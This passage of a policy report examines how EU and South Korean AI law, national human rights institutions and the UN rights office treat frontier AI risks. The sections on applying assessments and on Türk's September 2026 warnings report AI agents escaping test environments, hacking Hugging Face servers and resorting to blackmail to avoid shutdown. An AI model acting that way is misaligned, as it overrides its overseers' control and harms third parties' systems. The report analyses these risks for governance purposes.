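The EU has gone further and written an assessment into law, though the duty has not yet taken effect. The European Commission's *Article 27* gives the wording that legislators adopted in 2024. The duty applies only to some "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess most kinds of high-risk system before they first use them. Organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same for those systems.

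A deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI products.

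The developer of a general-purpose model has no duty under this article unless it is also one of these deployers. A welfare office that used a chatbot to help decide who receives benefits would assess that use, but would have no reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. The article also doesn't cover ordinary private employers, such as a retailer whose hiring software rejects mothers.

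Two details of the law's wording make rare disasters harder to include. Legislators exempted high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, from the assessment, although a failure there could hurt many people at once. They also used "likely" in describing both the people affected and the harms to assess. A deployer could reasonably read this as permission to leave out remote possibilities, and ENNHRI's footnote about severe but unlikely risks cannot change the law's text.

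ENNHRI issued its statement to influence the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must write for deployers. It wanted the first question to be whether the organisation needs AI at all, which HUDERIA calls a "zero question". ENNHRI feared that organisations would hand the assessment to their data protection officers to save effort, and asked for people with wider human rights expertise. It also wanted organisations to consult those affected, publish their findings and repeat the assessment throughout the system's life.

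The eighth recommendation in ENNHRI's statement comes closest to frontier risk. ENNHRI asked deployers to consider harm to society as a whole, and supported this with the Act's definition of "systemic risk". That definition belongs to the rules on the most capable general-purpose models, but ENNHRI did not mention this. Its example was social media algorithms that polarise voters by promoting extreme views. On the four-grade scale, the statement rates "mentions" at most for general-purpose models, and "silent" for catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

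Article 27 is narrow because developers and deployers assess different things. According to ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, companies that develop AI systems have their own duties to assess risk, and the deployer's assessment adds the effects specific to the context of use. ECNL and the Danish Institute wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) mainly for deployers, especially public authorities. In 2020, the Institute had addressed companies that design technology. The audience probably changed because Article 27 obliges deployers to act, not because the Institute took a narrower view of who can cause harm.

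#### South Korea

South Korea's AI law asks businesses to "make efforts" to assess products that use high-impact AI before offering them. The government's *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* ("AI impact assessment guideline", 2026) explains how. The human rights commission had called for this kind of assessment in 2022, but it did not write the guideline.

South Korea's list of high-impact uses is better suited to extreme harm than Article 27 in one respect, because it includes energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities. Borrowing from UNESCO, the government also asks assessors to consider people whom a product might affect unexpectedly, and to imagine extreme or improbable situations so that they can prepare for them. It advises bringing in outside experts to help.

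Assessors then judge how likely each scenario is and carry only the most relevant ones forward. They could therefore identify an unlikely catastrophe while brainstorming but drop it before anyone has to plan for it. This is nearly the opposite of the UN's rule, which keeps a severe harm near the top of the list even if it is unlikely.

The South Korean government also explains who should assess a product built on another company's model. In its example, one company supplies a foundation model and another uses it to build software that grades students. The second company does the assessment, which mainly examines the students' rights. Supplying the model does not by itself make the first company the assessor, though it would be responsible for assessing any high-impact service it offered itself.

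The guideline's sorting of rights has a similar effect. It links AI in general to the rights to privacy, equality, property and control over personal information. The right to life appears only among the rights that a particular product might affect. Examples include a missed cancer diagnosis, a faulty ventilator, a self-driving car that misreads the road and a military system that mistakes civilians for a threat. In each case the AI makes an error, whereas a model that helps an attacker may be working exactly as its user wishes.

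The government and the human rights commission also differ over human dignity, which was the basis of the commission's opinion on the draft decree. The guideline states that dignity is not a useful category for an impact assessment because in constitutional law it only supplements more specific rights. That may be sound drafting advice, but it removes a broad principle that could have covered dangers missing from the list.

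The table compares these tools, and HUDERIA, on the points that matter most for a frontier model.

| Tool | Who assesses | When | Is the developer of a general-purpose model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Institute's guidance, 2020 | Companies involved in digital products and services | The company decides | Yes, if it chooses to use the guidance |
| Australian commission's banking tool, 2023 | Banks | When building AI into decisions | No |
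| Ontario commission's tool | Developers, managers and owners of AI systems | Throughout the system's life | Yes, if it chooses, but only for discrimination |
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Public bodies and certain other deployers | Before first use, with later updates | No, unless it is also such a deployer |
| South Korea's AI law | Businesses offering high-impact AI products | Before offering the product | Only for high-impact products of its own |
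| HUDERIA | Any public or private organisation | Throughout the system's life | Yes, if it chooses to use the guidance |

### A worked example

Suppose a company makes a general-purpose model and sells a hiring tool built on it. In this invented example, the tool screens 40,000 applicants a year and has a 30% chance of being unlawfully biased. The model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that harms a million people. The company's assessment team is small and must decide which problem to work on first.

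The simplest approach is to multiply the number of people by the probability. For the hiring tool this gives 40,000 × 0.3 = 12,000 people a year, if a biased tool counts as harming everyone it screens. For the model it gives 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100. Many organisations prefer a matrix, scoring severity and likelihood from one to five and multiplying the scores.

| Method | Hiring tool | Model | Which comes first? |
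|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of people harmed a year | 12,000 | 100 | Hiring tool |
| Five-point matrix, severity × likelihood | 3 × 4 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Hiring tool |
| Irreversible severity first | Serious but largely reparable | Mass harm, much of it irreparable | Model |

The expected numbers give all harms equal weight, so if the attack would kill its victims, each death counts the same as an unfair screening. With 12,000 expected unfair screenings and 100 expected deaths, anyone who thinks a death is more than 120 times as bad as an unfair screening, as most people probably do, should put the model first under this method too.

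The matrix has a different weakness, which is that its severity score stops at five. An attack that killed 100 million people would score no higher than one that killed a million, although expected deaths would rise from 100 to 10,000 a year. The lowest likelihood score may also have to cover probabilities of both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. With severity fixed at five, the model would outrank the hiring tool only if its likelihood score rose to three, which a frontier risk might not reach until it was too late to act.

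Dealing with irreversible harm first avoids these problems, and the company can do it without an accurate estimate of probability. This helps because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a model will enable such an attack. But the rule gives little help in choosing between several severe, irreversible catastrophes when one may be a thousand times more likely than another, so the company has to consider probability at that point.

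The rule also allows the company to check its hiring tool for bias while it studies pathogens. The check might take a few weeks, and different staff could do it. The United Nations guide tells companies to ask whether they can address their harms in parallel before ranking them.

The rule is for ranking harms within one company. It doesn't cover how a human rights commission divides its staff between hiring software and frontier models, so a commission that works only on hiring software is not breaking the Guiding Principles.

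### Applying the method to a frontier model

A developer assessing a new frontier model in this way would struggle to describe the context of use. The UN commentary on Principle 18 says that the purpose is to understand "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". People use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes, most of which the developer cannot list. The developer could instead describe what the model can do and test its most dangerous abilities, but that would depart from the usual form of assessment.

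Identifying rights-holders looks just as difficult, since the possible victims of an epidemic include nearly everyone, but the method is more flexible on this point. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot consult the people affected can turn to independent experts, who in this case might be biologists and security specialists. South Korea's category of people affected unexpectedly includes the general public. So an assessment can continue without a known victim, whereas a discrimination complaint would fail.

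The most serious obstacle is the practice of assigning the assessment to the deployer. Someone planning an attack will not complete one, and a bank that uses the same model legitimately can neither see nor control what the attacker does. Loss of control could begin before deployment. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment in September 2026, there was no outside deployer to carry out an assessment. The Guiding Principles can cover such cases because they apply to all of a company's activities and call for due diligence as early as possible. They also name a product launch as a time for assessment.

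In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe asks assessors to consider the risk of misuse, including uses beyond the system's intended purpose, and how much risk the AI adds to what already exists. Both questions would suit a developer well. For biological weapons, the second means comparing what a novice could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with textbooks and a search engine, which is close to what developers try to measure in their own tests.

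The developer's responsibility for what its users do is less clear. The United Nations guide mentions companies accused of supplying chemicals to someone who used them to commit genocide. The usual legal standard for aiding a crime is that the supplier knew it was giving practical assistance, and a developer with millions of anonymous users would rarely know this about any one of them. But the Principles expect a company to use whatever influence it has over those who do harm. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can block a user or withdraw the model. It loses most of that influence when it publishes a model for anyone to download, which is a reason to do the assessment before publication.

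Later review is also limited, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model that other people already hold. Remedy is an even weaker safeguard, since compensation would do little after a mass attack and the developer might be unable to pay it. Loss of control in the strict sense would be irreversible almost by definition. The method would then depend on prevention, including the option of not releasing the model or stopping its training.

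Developers already do part of this work without calling it a human rights assessment. In 2025, some companies added safeguards to keep their AI from helping with biological weapons because the potential harm was severe, though they had not established that it was likely. The UN's rule recommends this approach. A human rights assessment would add a duty to consult outsiders and consider everyone whose rights are at risk, but it would not provide the technical tests.

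Some organisations have also tried to combine the two approaches. The OECD's due diligence guidance for companies that develop or use AI shows how each step corresponds to existing frameworks for managing AI risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to an assessment of a frontier model. According to the South Korean government, which drew on the code for its own guideline, developers identify systemic risks, write scenarios for each and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Those risks include harm to public safety and fundamental rights, and developers must do the assessment themselves.

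## What European AI law lets rights bodies examine, and where general-purpose models fall

The EU's AI Act lets rights bodies in member states obtain documents about some AI systems and ask a regulator to have a system tested. These powers suit recruitment software well but hardly reach frontier models, because the Act puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models and gives rights bodies no matching power over them.

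### Systems and models

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models and lists them separately in its scope article, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained component inside it.

A company's duties for an AI system depend mainly on how the system is used. High-risk uses include hiring, credit decisions and policing. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it) must manage the risks, examine its data for bias and write technical documentation. National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce these rules.

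Developers' duties for general-purpose models depend largely on the model's capability. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, particularly before first release, and protect them against cyberattack. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, the evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Under *Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, the Commission has "exclusive powers" over these rules and must entrust the work to its AI Office. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of centralised expertise. This is sensible because few national regulators could test a frontier model well, but it takes oversight of these models away from the national authorities through which rights bodies work.

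### What a rights body can obtain

Article 77 of the Act covers public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. If several women tell an equality body that a large employer's screening software seems to reject mothers, the body can ask the market surveillance authority for any information it needs for its mandate. If the authority doesn't have the information, it must request it from the provider or the employer "without undue delay".

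If the documents do not show whether the software broke the law, the equality body can make a reasoned request for a technical test. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. The equality body must keep what it learns confidential. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows the current wording beside the 2024 version.

The equality body may also hear of a problem without asking. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days, and the authority must tell Article 77 bodies about those that infringe fundamental rights law. Deaths must be reported within 10 days, but the article does not require the authority to pass on a report of a death that involves no such infringement.

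With these powers, an equality body could examine the software before anyone had to sue over it, which could spare a worker much of what Pa Edrissa Manjang went through in Britain.

If the same body feared that a frontier model would help an untrained person make a pathogen, Article 77 would not give it a clear way to get the developer's test results, because the body has to ask a market surveillance authority, and that term normally means a national regulator. The body also could not request a test, because the provision on testing covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92, and adopted detailed rules for doing so in 2026. The equality body would have to persuade a national authority to ask the Commission to use its powers over models, which the authority may do only where it needs that help with its own tasks.

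| What the rights body wants | Recruitment tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Yes, through the national authority (Article 77) | No clear route |
| A technical test | Yes, on a reasoned request (Article 77) | No, but the Commission can evaluate the model (Article 92) |
| Notice of a serious incident | Yes, if it infringes fundamental rights law (Article 73) | Not under Article 73 |
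| Enforcement | The national authority can act | The national authority can ask the Commission to act (Article 88) |

A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model falls between these two cases. The AI Office, rather than a national regulator, supervises such systems under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and the courts, but not hiring. If the developer of a frontier model sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but national regulators would still supervise a retailer that used the tool.

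It is unclear whether a rights body could send an Article 77 request about such a tool to the AI Office. The amending law gives the office "the same role and responsibility" as a market surveillance authority for these systems, which suggests that a rights body could, but Article 77 does not name the office. Even a successful request might produce documents only about the recruitment tool, not the underlying model's other capabilities.

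### What the networks asked for in 2023

The European networks of rights bodies tried to close this gap before the Act became law. In 2023, ENNHRI adopted a common position in which it welcomed the Act as ambitious and recommended ways to protect fundamental rights better. The network's brief summary of the position does not mention general-purpose models, but this is only weak evidence that the position itself omits them.

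By late 2023, Parliament, the Council and the Commission were in their final talks, called the trilogue, and were discussing rules for foundation models, including stricter rules for "high impact" models. In a joint statement to the negotiators, Equinet and ENNHRI asked for the same access to the AI Office's technical documentation that they expected for high-risk systems. They wanted the AI Office to notify them whenever it identified a risk to fundamental rights. They also asked for the right to complain to it in their own name "without any identifiable victims", which would have removed one obstacle to complaining about a model that might aid a mass attack.

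Equinet and ENNHRI welcomed the plan to vet high-impact models before release, and wanted independent vetting for all foundation models. Under their proposal, the testers would need expertise in equality and fundamental rights and would have to consult affected people and civil society.

These proposals count as "recommends" on general-purpose models and are more detailed than the South Korean commission's, which came two years later. The statement does not address catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The networks used "systemic harm" to mean harm to equality and fundamental rights, which also explains why they wanted to vet every model. A small model can be as biased as a large one, whereas it is mostly the most capable models that raise concerns about help with biological weapons. Someone worried chiefly about weapons might have preferred to concentrate scarce testers on those few models.

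Article 77, as legislators adopted it in 2024, covered only high-risk systems. If negotiators had accepted the requests, rights bodies could have read a frontier developer's test results, including any on weapons, even if they had not thought to ask about weapons in 2023.

ENNHRI and Equinet also tried to influence the Council of Europe's AI convention. In their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, they called for each country to have an independent supervisor that could investigate, decide individual complaints and impose sanctions. The supervisor would have access to all necessary information, including source code, under strict confidentiality. They also proposed a standing group of rights bodies, AI researchers and developers to advise the convention's committee.

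That statement does not address any of the three questions used for grading, although a supervisor with those powers could have examined a frontier model. The networks were designing an institution and did not discuss particular technologies, so the omission is weak evidence of their priorities.

### The dispute over the code of practice

*Recital 110* of the Act lists frontier risks and discrimination together among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. These risks include biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, "harmful bias and discrimination", and threats to privacy. The recital refers to loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals help people interpret a law but do not impose duties, so developers needed more detail about what to assess.

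Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, if the authorities judge the code adequate. Its third draft, published in March 2025, required every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess loss of control, but put discrimination and privacy on a list of risks that were optional to assess.

The digital rights organisation CDT argued against this choice in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It said the drafters had read the law too narrowly by counting a risk as systemic only if it resulted from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas the Act says that systemic risk also grows with a model's reach. A modest bias could matter a great deal if thousands of products inherited it. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better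 than smaller ones did but were more prejudiced against it, so greater capability had made the discrimination worse.

The drafters thought that other rules dealt with these harms better, including the Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the law on online platforms, though they did not deny that the harms were serious. Their argument is fair for a biased hiring tool, because the harm appears in a particular product whose provider and user both have legal duties. It would be weaker for help with a pathogen, which may come from an ordinary chatbot that nobody classifies as high-risk.

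CDT replied that the other laws had gaps. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may be unable to remove a bias that comes from the model, since redesigning its own product doesn't retrain the model. The draft code also didn't require model developers to tell such companies how they had checked their data for bias. The platform rules that require risk assessments apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

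For each risk on the required list, a developer had to define a level it would consider unacceptable. It also had to set up a process for deciding not to release a model if its safeguards were inadequate. CDT wanted the same protection for fundamental rights, and did not ask the drafters to remove any risk already on the list.

Civil society participants in the drafting made a similar complaint to the Commission in April 2025. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), they objected that the draft had made measures on fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary.

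The final code, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to assess four named risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Discrimination is not one of them, but developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

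It is unclear whether any NHRI or equality body helped to draft the code. CDT and the 5Rights Foundation are non-governmental organisations. In March 2026, ENNHRI and Equinet listed their past work on the AI Act, including their recommendations and statements from the negotiations but nothing on the code. The list was not exhaustive, so the omission is only weak evidence that they stayed out of the drafting. If they did, they missed the process in which Europe decided in most detail how developers should handle loss of control, and where rights experts could also have argued for their own concerns.

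### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission then proposed to simplify the Act before most of it applied. ENNHRI and Equinet objected in a joint statement of 12 March 2026. The next day, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) sent the statement and its own comments to the Dutch Senate in *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). Senators were about to question two ministers about the Dutch negotiating position, so the institute had a chance to affect the law.

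Five of the networks' eight recommendations concerned the AI Act and three concerned the GDPR. None was about general-purpose models. The final law gave the networks some of what they wanted. It came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| What the networks recommended | What the final law does |
|---|---|
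| Keep the public register of systems whose providers claim an exemption from high-risk status | Keeps it, but providers enter less information |
| Keep rights bodies' direct access to documents | Sends requests through the market surveillance authority |
| Apply the high-risk duties from August 2026, or soon after | Applies them from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Limit the use of sensitive data in bias checks to what is strictly necessary | Includes that limit |
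| Keep the duty on companies to train staff in AI | Requires support for training, but no specific level of knowledge |

The second row matters most for what rights bodies can examine. The 2024 version of Article 77 did not restrict whom they could ask, so a body could write directly to a company. The networks feared that the new route would cause delays and let the market surveillance authority filter what rights bodies saw. They also thought it might conflict with an EU directive that entitles equality bodies to the information they need to establish discrimination, and with GANHRI's view that NHRIs must be free to examine documents without prior written notice.

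The European Parliament and Council responded in a recital that rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. An equality body that can already demand records from employers therefore loses little, but an ombudsman without such powers over private companies depends on the authority.

The amendment widened Article 77 in one respect, since it no longer limits document requests to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, as the 2024 version did. A rights body could now ask for an authority's files on a "nudification" app, which the Act has banned since 2 December 2026. The new wording also would not clearly exclude documents about a frontier model, if a national authority held any. The right to request a test still covers only high-risk systems.

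### The delay

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, with an earlier start if standards and guidance were ready, but the final law makes them fixed.

Article 77 has applied since August 2026, but until December 2027 a company that sells recruitment software does not have to write the technical documentation that an equality body would most want to see. The high-risk duties do not apply to a tool first sold before December 2027 unless the provider significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Private employers could therefore keep using an old screening program for years without its provider ever having to document it.

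The rules for frontier models kept their original timetable. Developers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In December 2026 the EU can therefore enforce its frontier-model rules, which give rights bodies almost no role, but it cannot yet enforce its rules on hiring software, where those bodies have the most to do. The drafters relied on the chapters on AI systems to justify leaving discrimination off the required list. The delay weakens that case because those chapters will not fully apply until more than two years after the code appeared.

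### Designation and money

Each member state had to publish a list of its Article 77 bodies by 2 November 2024. Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reported that Cyprus notified the Commission of its choices that month, including the data protection commissioner and the ombudsman (formally the Commissioner for Administration and the Protection of Human Rights). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has to publish the list for the EU's own institutions, according to the EDPS's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

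Article 77 does not guarantee adequate resources for the rights bodies listed under it, although equality bodies can cite separate EU directives that set minimum standards for their resources. By contrast, the Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, and a recital specifies that these include enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

The shortage came up when Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, met eight civil society experts in Paris in November 2025. His summary of the meeting, *Governing generative AI* (2026), records that governments are giving equality bodies and other national rights institutions new oversight tasks "without corresponding increases in resources". The summary reflects the discussion and not necessarily his own policy. When the Council of Europe announced the summary in March 2026, it listed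 funding for these bodies "to match the technical scale of AI" among the recommended actions.

The meeting was about generative AI, and the summary covers general-purpose models in some detail, including the false information they produce about people and the personal data that companies use to train them. It recommends that companies obtain consent before using such data. It does not discuss biological weapons or models that escape their operators' control. It uses "weaponisation" to mean the spread of political disinformation, and its passage on "losing control" is about personal data. Its closest discussion of mass harm is about military AI, where it calls for a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict.

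This is probably largely because O'Flaherty had invited specialists in subjects such as racism, children's rights, privacy and freedom of expression, who described the harms they knew.

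## What the institutions say together, and the UN human rights chief's warnings of September 2026

In April 2026, national human rights institutions from every region issued a long joint statement on digital technology that did not address frontier risk. Five months later, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and a human rights committee of the British Parliament proposed banning systems that might evade human control. All of them relied on human rights law, so that law alone can't explain the difference.

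### GANHRI's statement of April 2026

The statement came out of GANHRI's annual conference in Geneva. The 41-paragraph text is headed "Draft Outcome Statement" (GANHRI, 2026), so the final wording may differ in places. The institutions describe threats and make demands of states and companies in the first 25 paragraphs, and make their own promises in the other 16.

The members said they had seen serious threats in all regions, including unlawful surveillance, misuse of personal data, opaque algorithms, discriminatory profiling, online abuse and attempts to silence critics. They said the rights affected include privacy, freedom of expression, equality, participation, due process and access to a remedy.

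Most of their demands on AI concern public authorities. They wanted clear laws, safeguards before use and "meaningful human oversight" wherever AI affects areas such as policing, welfare, migration or health care. They also wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and obtain redress. They called for mandatory human rights impact assessments of the digital technologies that authorities use, to inform decisions about whether to keep using them. They wanted companies, including AI developers, to follow the UN's Guiding Principles and regularly assess high-risk AI systems.

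The members named AI in only nine of the statement's 41 paragraphs. Elsewhere they dealt with matters such as internet shutdowns, content moderation and people who have no access to digital services, which left little space for any one kind of AI. But they did cover military neurotechnology and the water that AI data centres consume, so they were willing to include technologies that are still young and harms that are spread across whole populations.

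The paragraph on military AI comes closest to addressing mass harm, and is the only one that mentions a risk to life. The members were concerned about armies' and security services' growing use of AI and neurotechnology, including "autonomous and predictive technologies", which they said carried risks to life, liberty and due process. They asked for rigorous safeguards and oversight, and for compliance with the law of armed conflict. They did not say that civilian AI posed a risk to life.

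GANHRI's statement does not mention general-purpose models, catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so it is "silent" on all three questions. A government could apply some of the statement's demands to frontier models, particularly the demand for due diligence by developers. The members also referred to the design and development of AI but asked nothing specific of the companies that train the largest models.

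This is partly because the members met before the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments. But *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a major international review, had already covered the risks before they met.

### How a joint text comes about

GANHRI does not say in the statement who wrote the first draft, or whether any institution proposed wording that the others rejected. The members reaffirmed their commitment "in accordance with our respective mandates, priorities, capacities, and national contexts", wording that an ombudsman with few powers and a commission that can go to court could both accept. A paragraph on frontier models would have required many institutions to take a position on something they had never studied. That may be why the statement has none, but there is no record that anyone considered including one.

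GANHRI, the UN Development Programme and the UN human rights office produced the Digital Readiness Toolkit in March 2026 with Norwegian funding. CADE's summary, *UNDP and GANHRI launch Digital Readiness Toolkit for national human rights institutions*, names Justin Nettman and Roqaya Dhaif as the co-authors. According to GANHRI's *Two new tools to support NHRIs on digital transformation and environmental rights*, a reference group of seven institutions, from Honduras, Malawi, Nepal, Nigeria, Oman, Palestine and Uruguay, gave practical advice to help keep the toolkit relevant. These seven are a small share of GANHRI's members.

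The same partnership produced a tool for monitoring the right to a healthy environment, which GANHRI says was a response to requests from its members. Institutions in Georgia, Malawi, Paraguay and Samoa tried it. If tools on AI are developed the same way, one on frontier risk would probably have to wait until enough members asked for it.

The toolkit helps institutions to modernise their own offices. It contains a five-level scale of digital maturity, from "Manual/Analog" to "Mature", and ten categories of risk, including AI, retaliation and political interference. It also discusses how an institution might use AI to sort documents or find patterns in complaints. Judging by CADE's summary, the toolkit addresses none of the three questions, which is unsurprising in a guide to office systems.

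Its case studies help explain why members might not have asked for anything on frontier models. Pakistan's commission resumed work in November 2021 with limited digital infrastructure. It started with basic repairs and email, and only then built a system to deal with a backlog of more than 10,000 complaints. Nigeria's commission moved complaint registration online during the 2020 lockdowns and reported more than two million complaints in 2024. An institution in either position has an obvious use for a better complaints system. It could still write about frontier risk, which takes far less equipment than testing a model, but that work would compete with complaints from people already waiting for an answer.

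The Asia Pacific Forum, the regional network, has a working group on AI and human rights, which held its first thematic session on 3 September 2026. The network's *APF Working Group on AI and Human Rights Holds First Thematic Session* (2026) describes the topic as the use of AI and digital tools inside the institutions. Dhaif, the toolkit's co-author, was the guest expert. The members agreed on minimum safeguards, such as keeping sensitive data out of external AI tools, having a person review anything AI helps produce, and planning for system failures. The network's account does not cover any of the three questions.

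Members called this one of their most urgent shared priorities. They hold the names of victims and witnesses, and a leak could put those people in danger. Some institutions had appointed staff to lead on AI, while others were still using it informally. The session also shows how a topic can spread between networks, as one of the toolkit's authors brought its approach from GANHRI to the Asia Pacific Forum. The forum may hold another session to work through the toolkit in detail.

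UNESCO and GANHRI's autumn 2026 brief is intended for monitoring the digital environment. That purpose could cover frontier models but does not have to, so it is not enough on its own to grade the brief.

### The UN human rights office before September

Türk heads the UN human rights office, which is separate from the national institutions but works closely with them. Well before he made his argument about extreme risk, the office held views that partly supported it. It had listed freedom from physical harm among the rights that generative AI may affect, and it thought that states should prohibit AI systems whose risks nobody could adequately reduce.

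Early in 2026, though, Türk's priorities resembled those of the national institutions. In *UN rights chief*, a UN News interview held at an AI summit in New Delhi in February, Sharma (2026) asked him about the biggest human rights risks from AI's rapid expansion. Türk first named inequity, meaning that a few parts of the world develop and benefit from AI, and then bias and discrimination. He wanted companies to assess the impact on human rights when they design, launch and market AI tools, and compared this with the long testing of new medicines.

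Later in the interview he said that AI reminded him of Frankenstein's monster, because "you develop something that you don't control anymore". He was talking about developers with a superficial knowledge of fundamental principles, and his example was hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar, a case in which the companies could have changed or switched off their systems. The remark is about technology with social effects that its makers did not foresee, so its rating on loss of control is "mentions" at most, even though the quotation alone sounds like a warning about it.

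On 18 June 2026 the office published a study of states' duties throughout the life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the study recommends states treat due diligence as continuous, from design and training data to remedies, and keep public registers of the AI that governments use. The study also recommends that states regulate companies throughout the supply chain, including developers and the firms that provide computing infrastructure.

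The office described AI's risks as systemic, large-scale and hard to detect, which could lead into a discussion of frontier models, but the examples in CADE's summary are discrimination, surveillance, loss of privacy, automated refusal of public services, biased decisions and military or security uses. The summary does not address any of the three questions. Even so, the office again recommended that states prohibit AI systems with serious risks that they cannot effectively reduce, and it wanted oversight to start before a system was in use, so Türk's later demands needed no new legal principle.

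### The speech of 7 September

In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) opened a session of the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September with a half-hour speech about the state of human rights. He discussed the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, the climate, poverty and discrimination, and spent a few minutes on AI. He said that he, like some people inside the industry, was worried that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He considered a system "too powerful" if it broke out of its test environment or resorted to blackmail to stop its developers from turning it off.

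The UN human rights chief called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI. At a minimum, he wanted countries that host AI or are involved in its supply chains to agree on red lines, presumably things that no developer may build or allow. The minimum also included independent verification, so that governments need not take a company's word for what its models can do, and much closer cooperation by companies on security. He added that governments needed to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

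Türk did not say which incidents he had in mind. In Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026), a spokesperson for his office pointed to one from July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. She said the incident suggested that frontier AI's abilities were advancing faster than the safeguards. Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* reports that OpenAI later said the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full access to one. Anthropic, Meta and other companies had reported similar incidents during testing.

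The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for part of what Türk said. The agents left the environment OpenAI had built for them and interfered with another company's computers, so the risk was no longer confined to a laboratory. The incident is much weaker evidence of a threat to humanity. Türk did not explain how such an incident could lead to one, and his spokesperson described damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, which would be grave but not existential.

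His use of industry insiders is also a little awkward, because in the same speech he complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI and that their talk of freedom meant little more than freedom to exploit people's data. A sceptic could ask why he trusted the industry's warnings but not its promises. One answer is that warning about one's own product is usually against one's interest, although it can also advertise the product's power. Independent verification would help because it would test both the warnings and the promises.

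On the four-grade scale, the speech rates "recommends" for loss of control, because Türk described AI that resists its developers and then asked states and companies to act. It rates the same for general-purpose models if "advanced AI" means frontier models, as his spokesperson's example suggests. These grades are somewhat generous, because the speech contains almost no analysis. It does not address catastrophic misuse. In a separate passage on Ukraine, Türk condemned the reported use of fully autonomous drones and joined calls to prohibit weapons that kill without human involvement.

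*UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, a shortened text from the UN's Geneva office (UNOG), keeps the call for guarantees but omits the sentences about existential risk and AI escaping. The editors probably wanted to save space, since they also cut the sentence on jobs, democracy and the environment. Someone who read only this version could take the passage for a general appeal for AI safety and rate it "silent" on loss of control.

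### The letter of 14 September

Türk had promised the council that he would write to AI companies, and a week later he sent an open letter to countries and developers. He wrote that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", which would affect generations to come, according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026).

Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), which carries UN News's account of the letter, gives Türk's requests in more detail. He asked countries that host frontier AI companies to require them to report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, and to have the capabilities of the companies' AI verified. He said American and Chinese companies lead in frontier AI, and asked the two countries to align their rules so that neither would weaken its own to attract or keep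 developers. He also asked all states to work through international organisations towards a consensus on governing AI.

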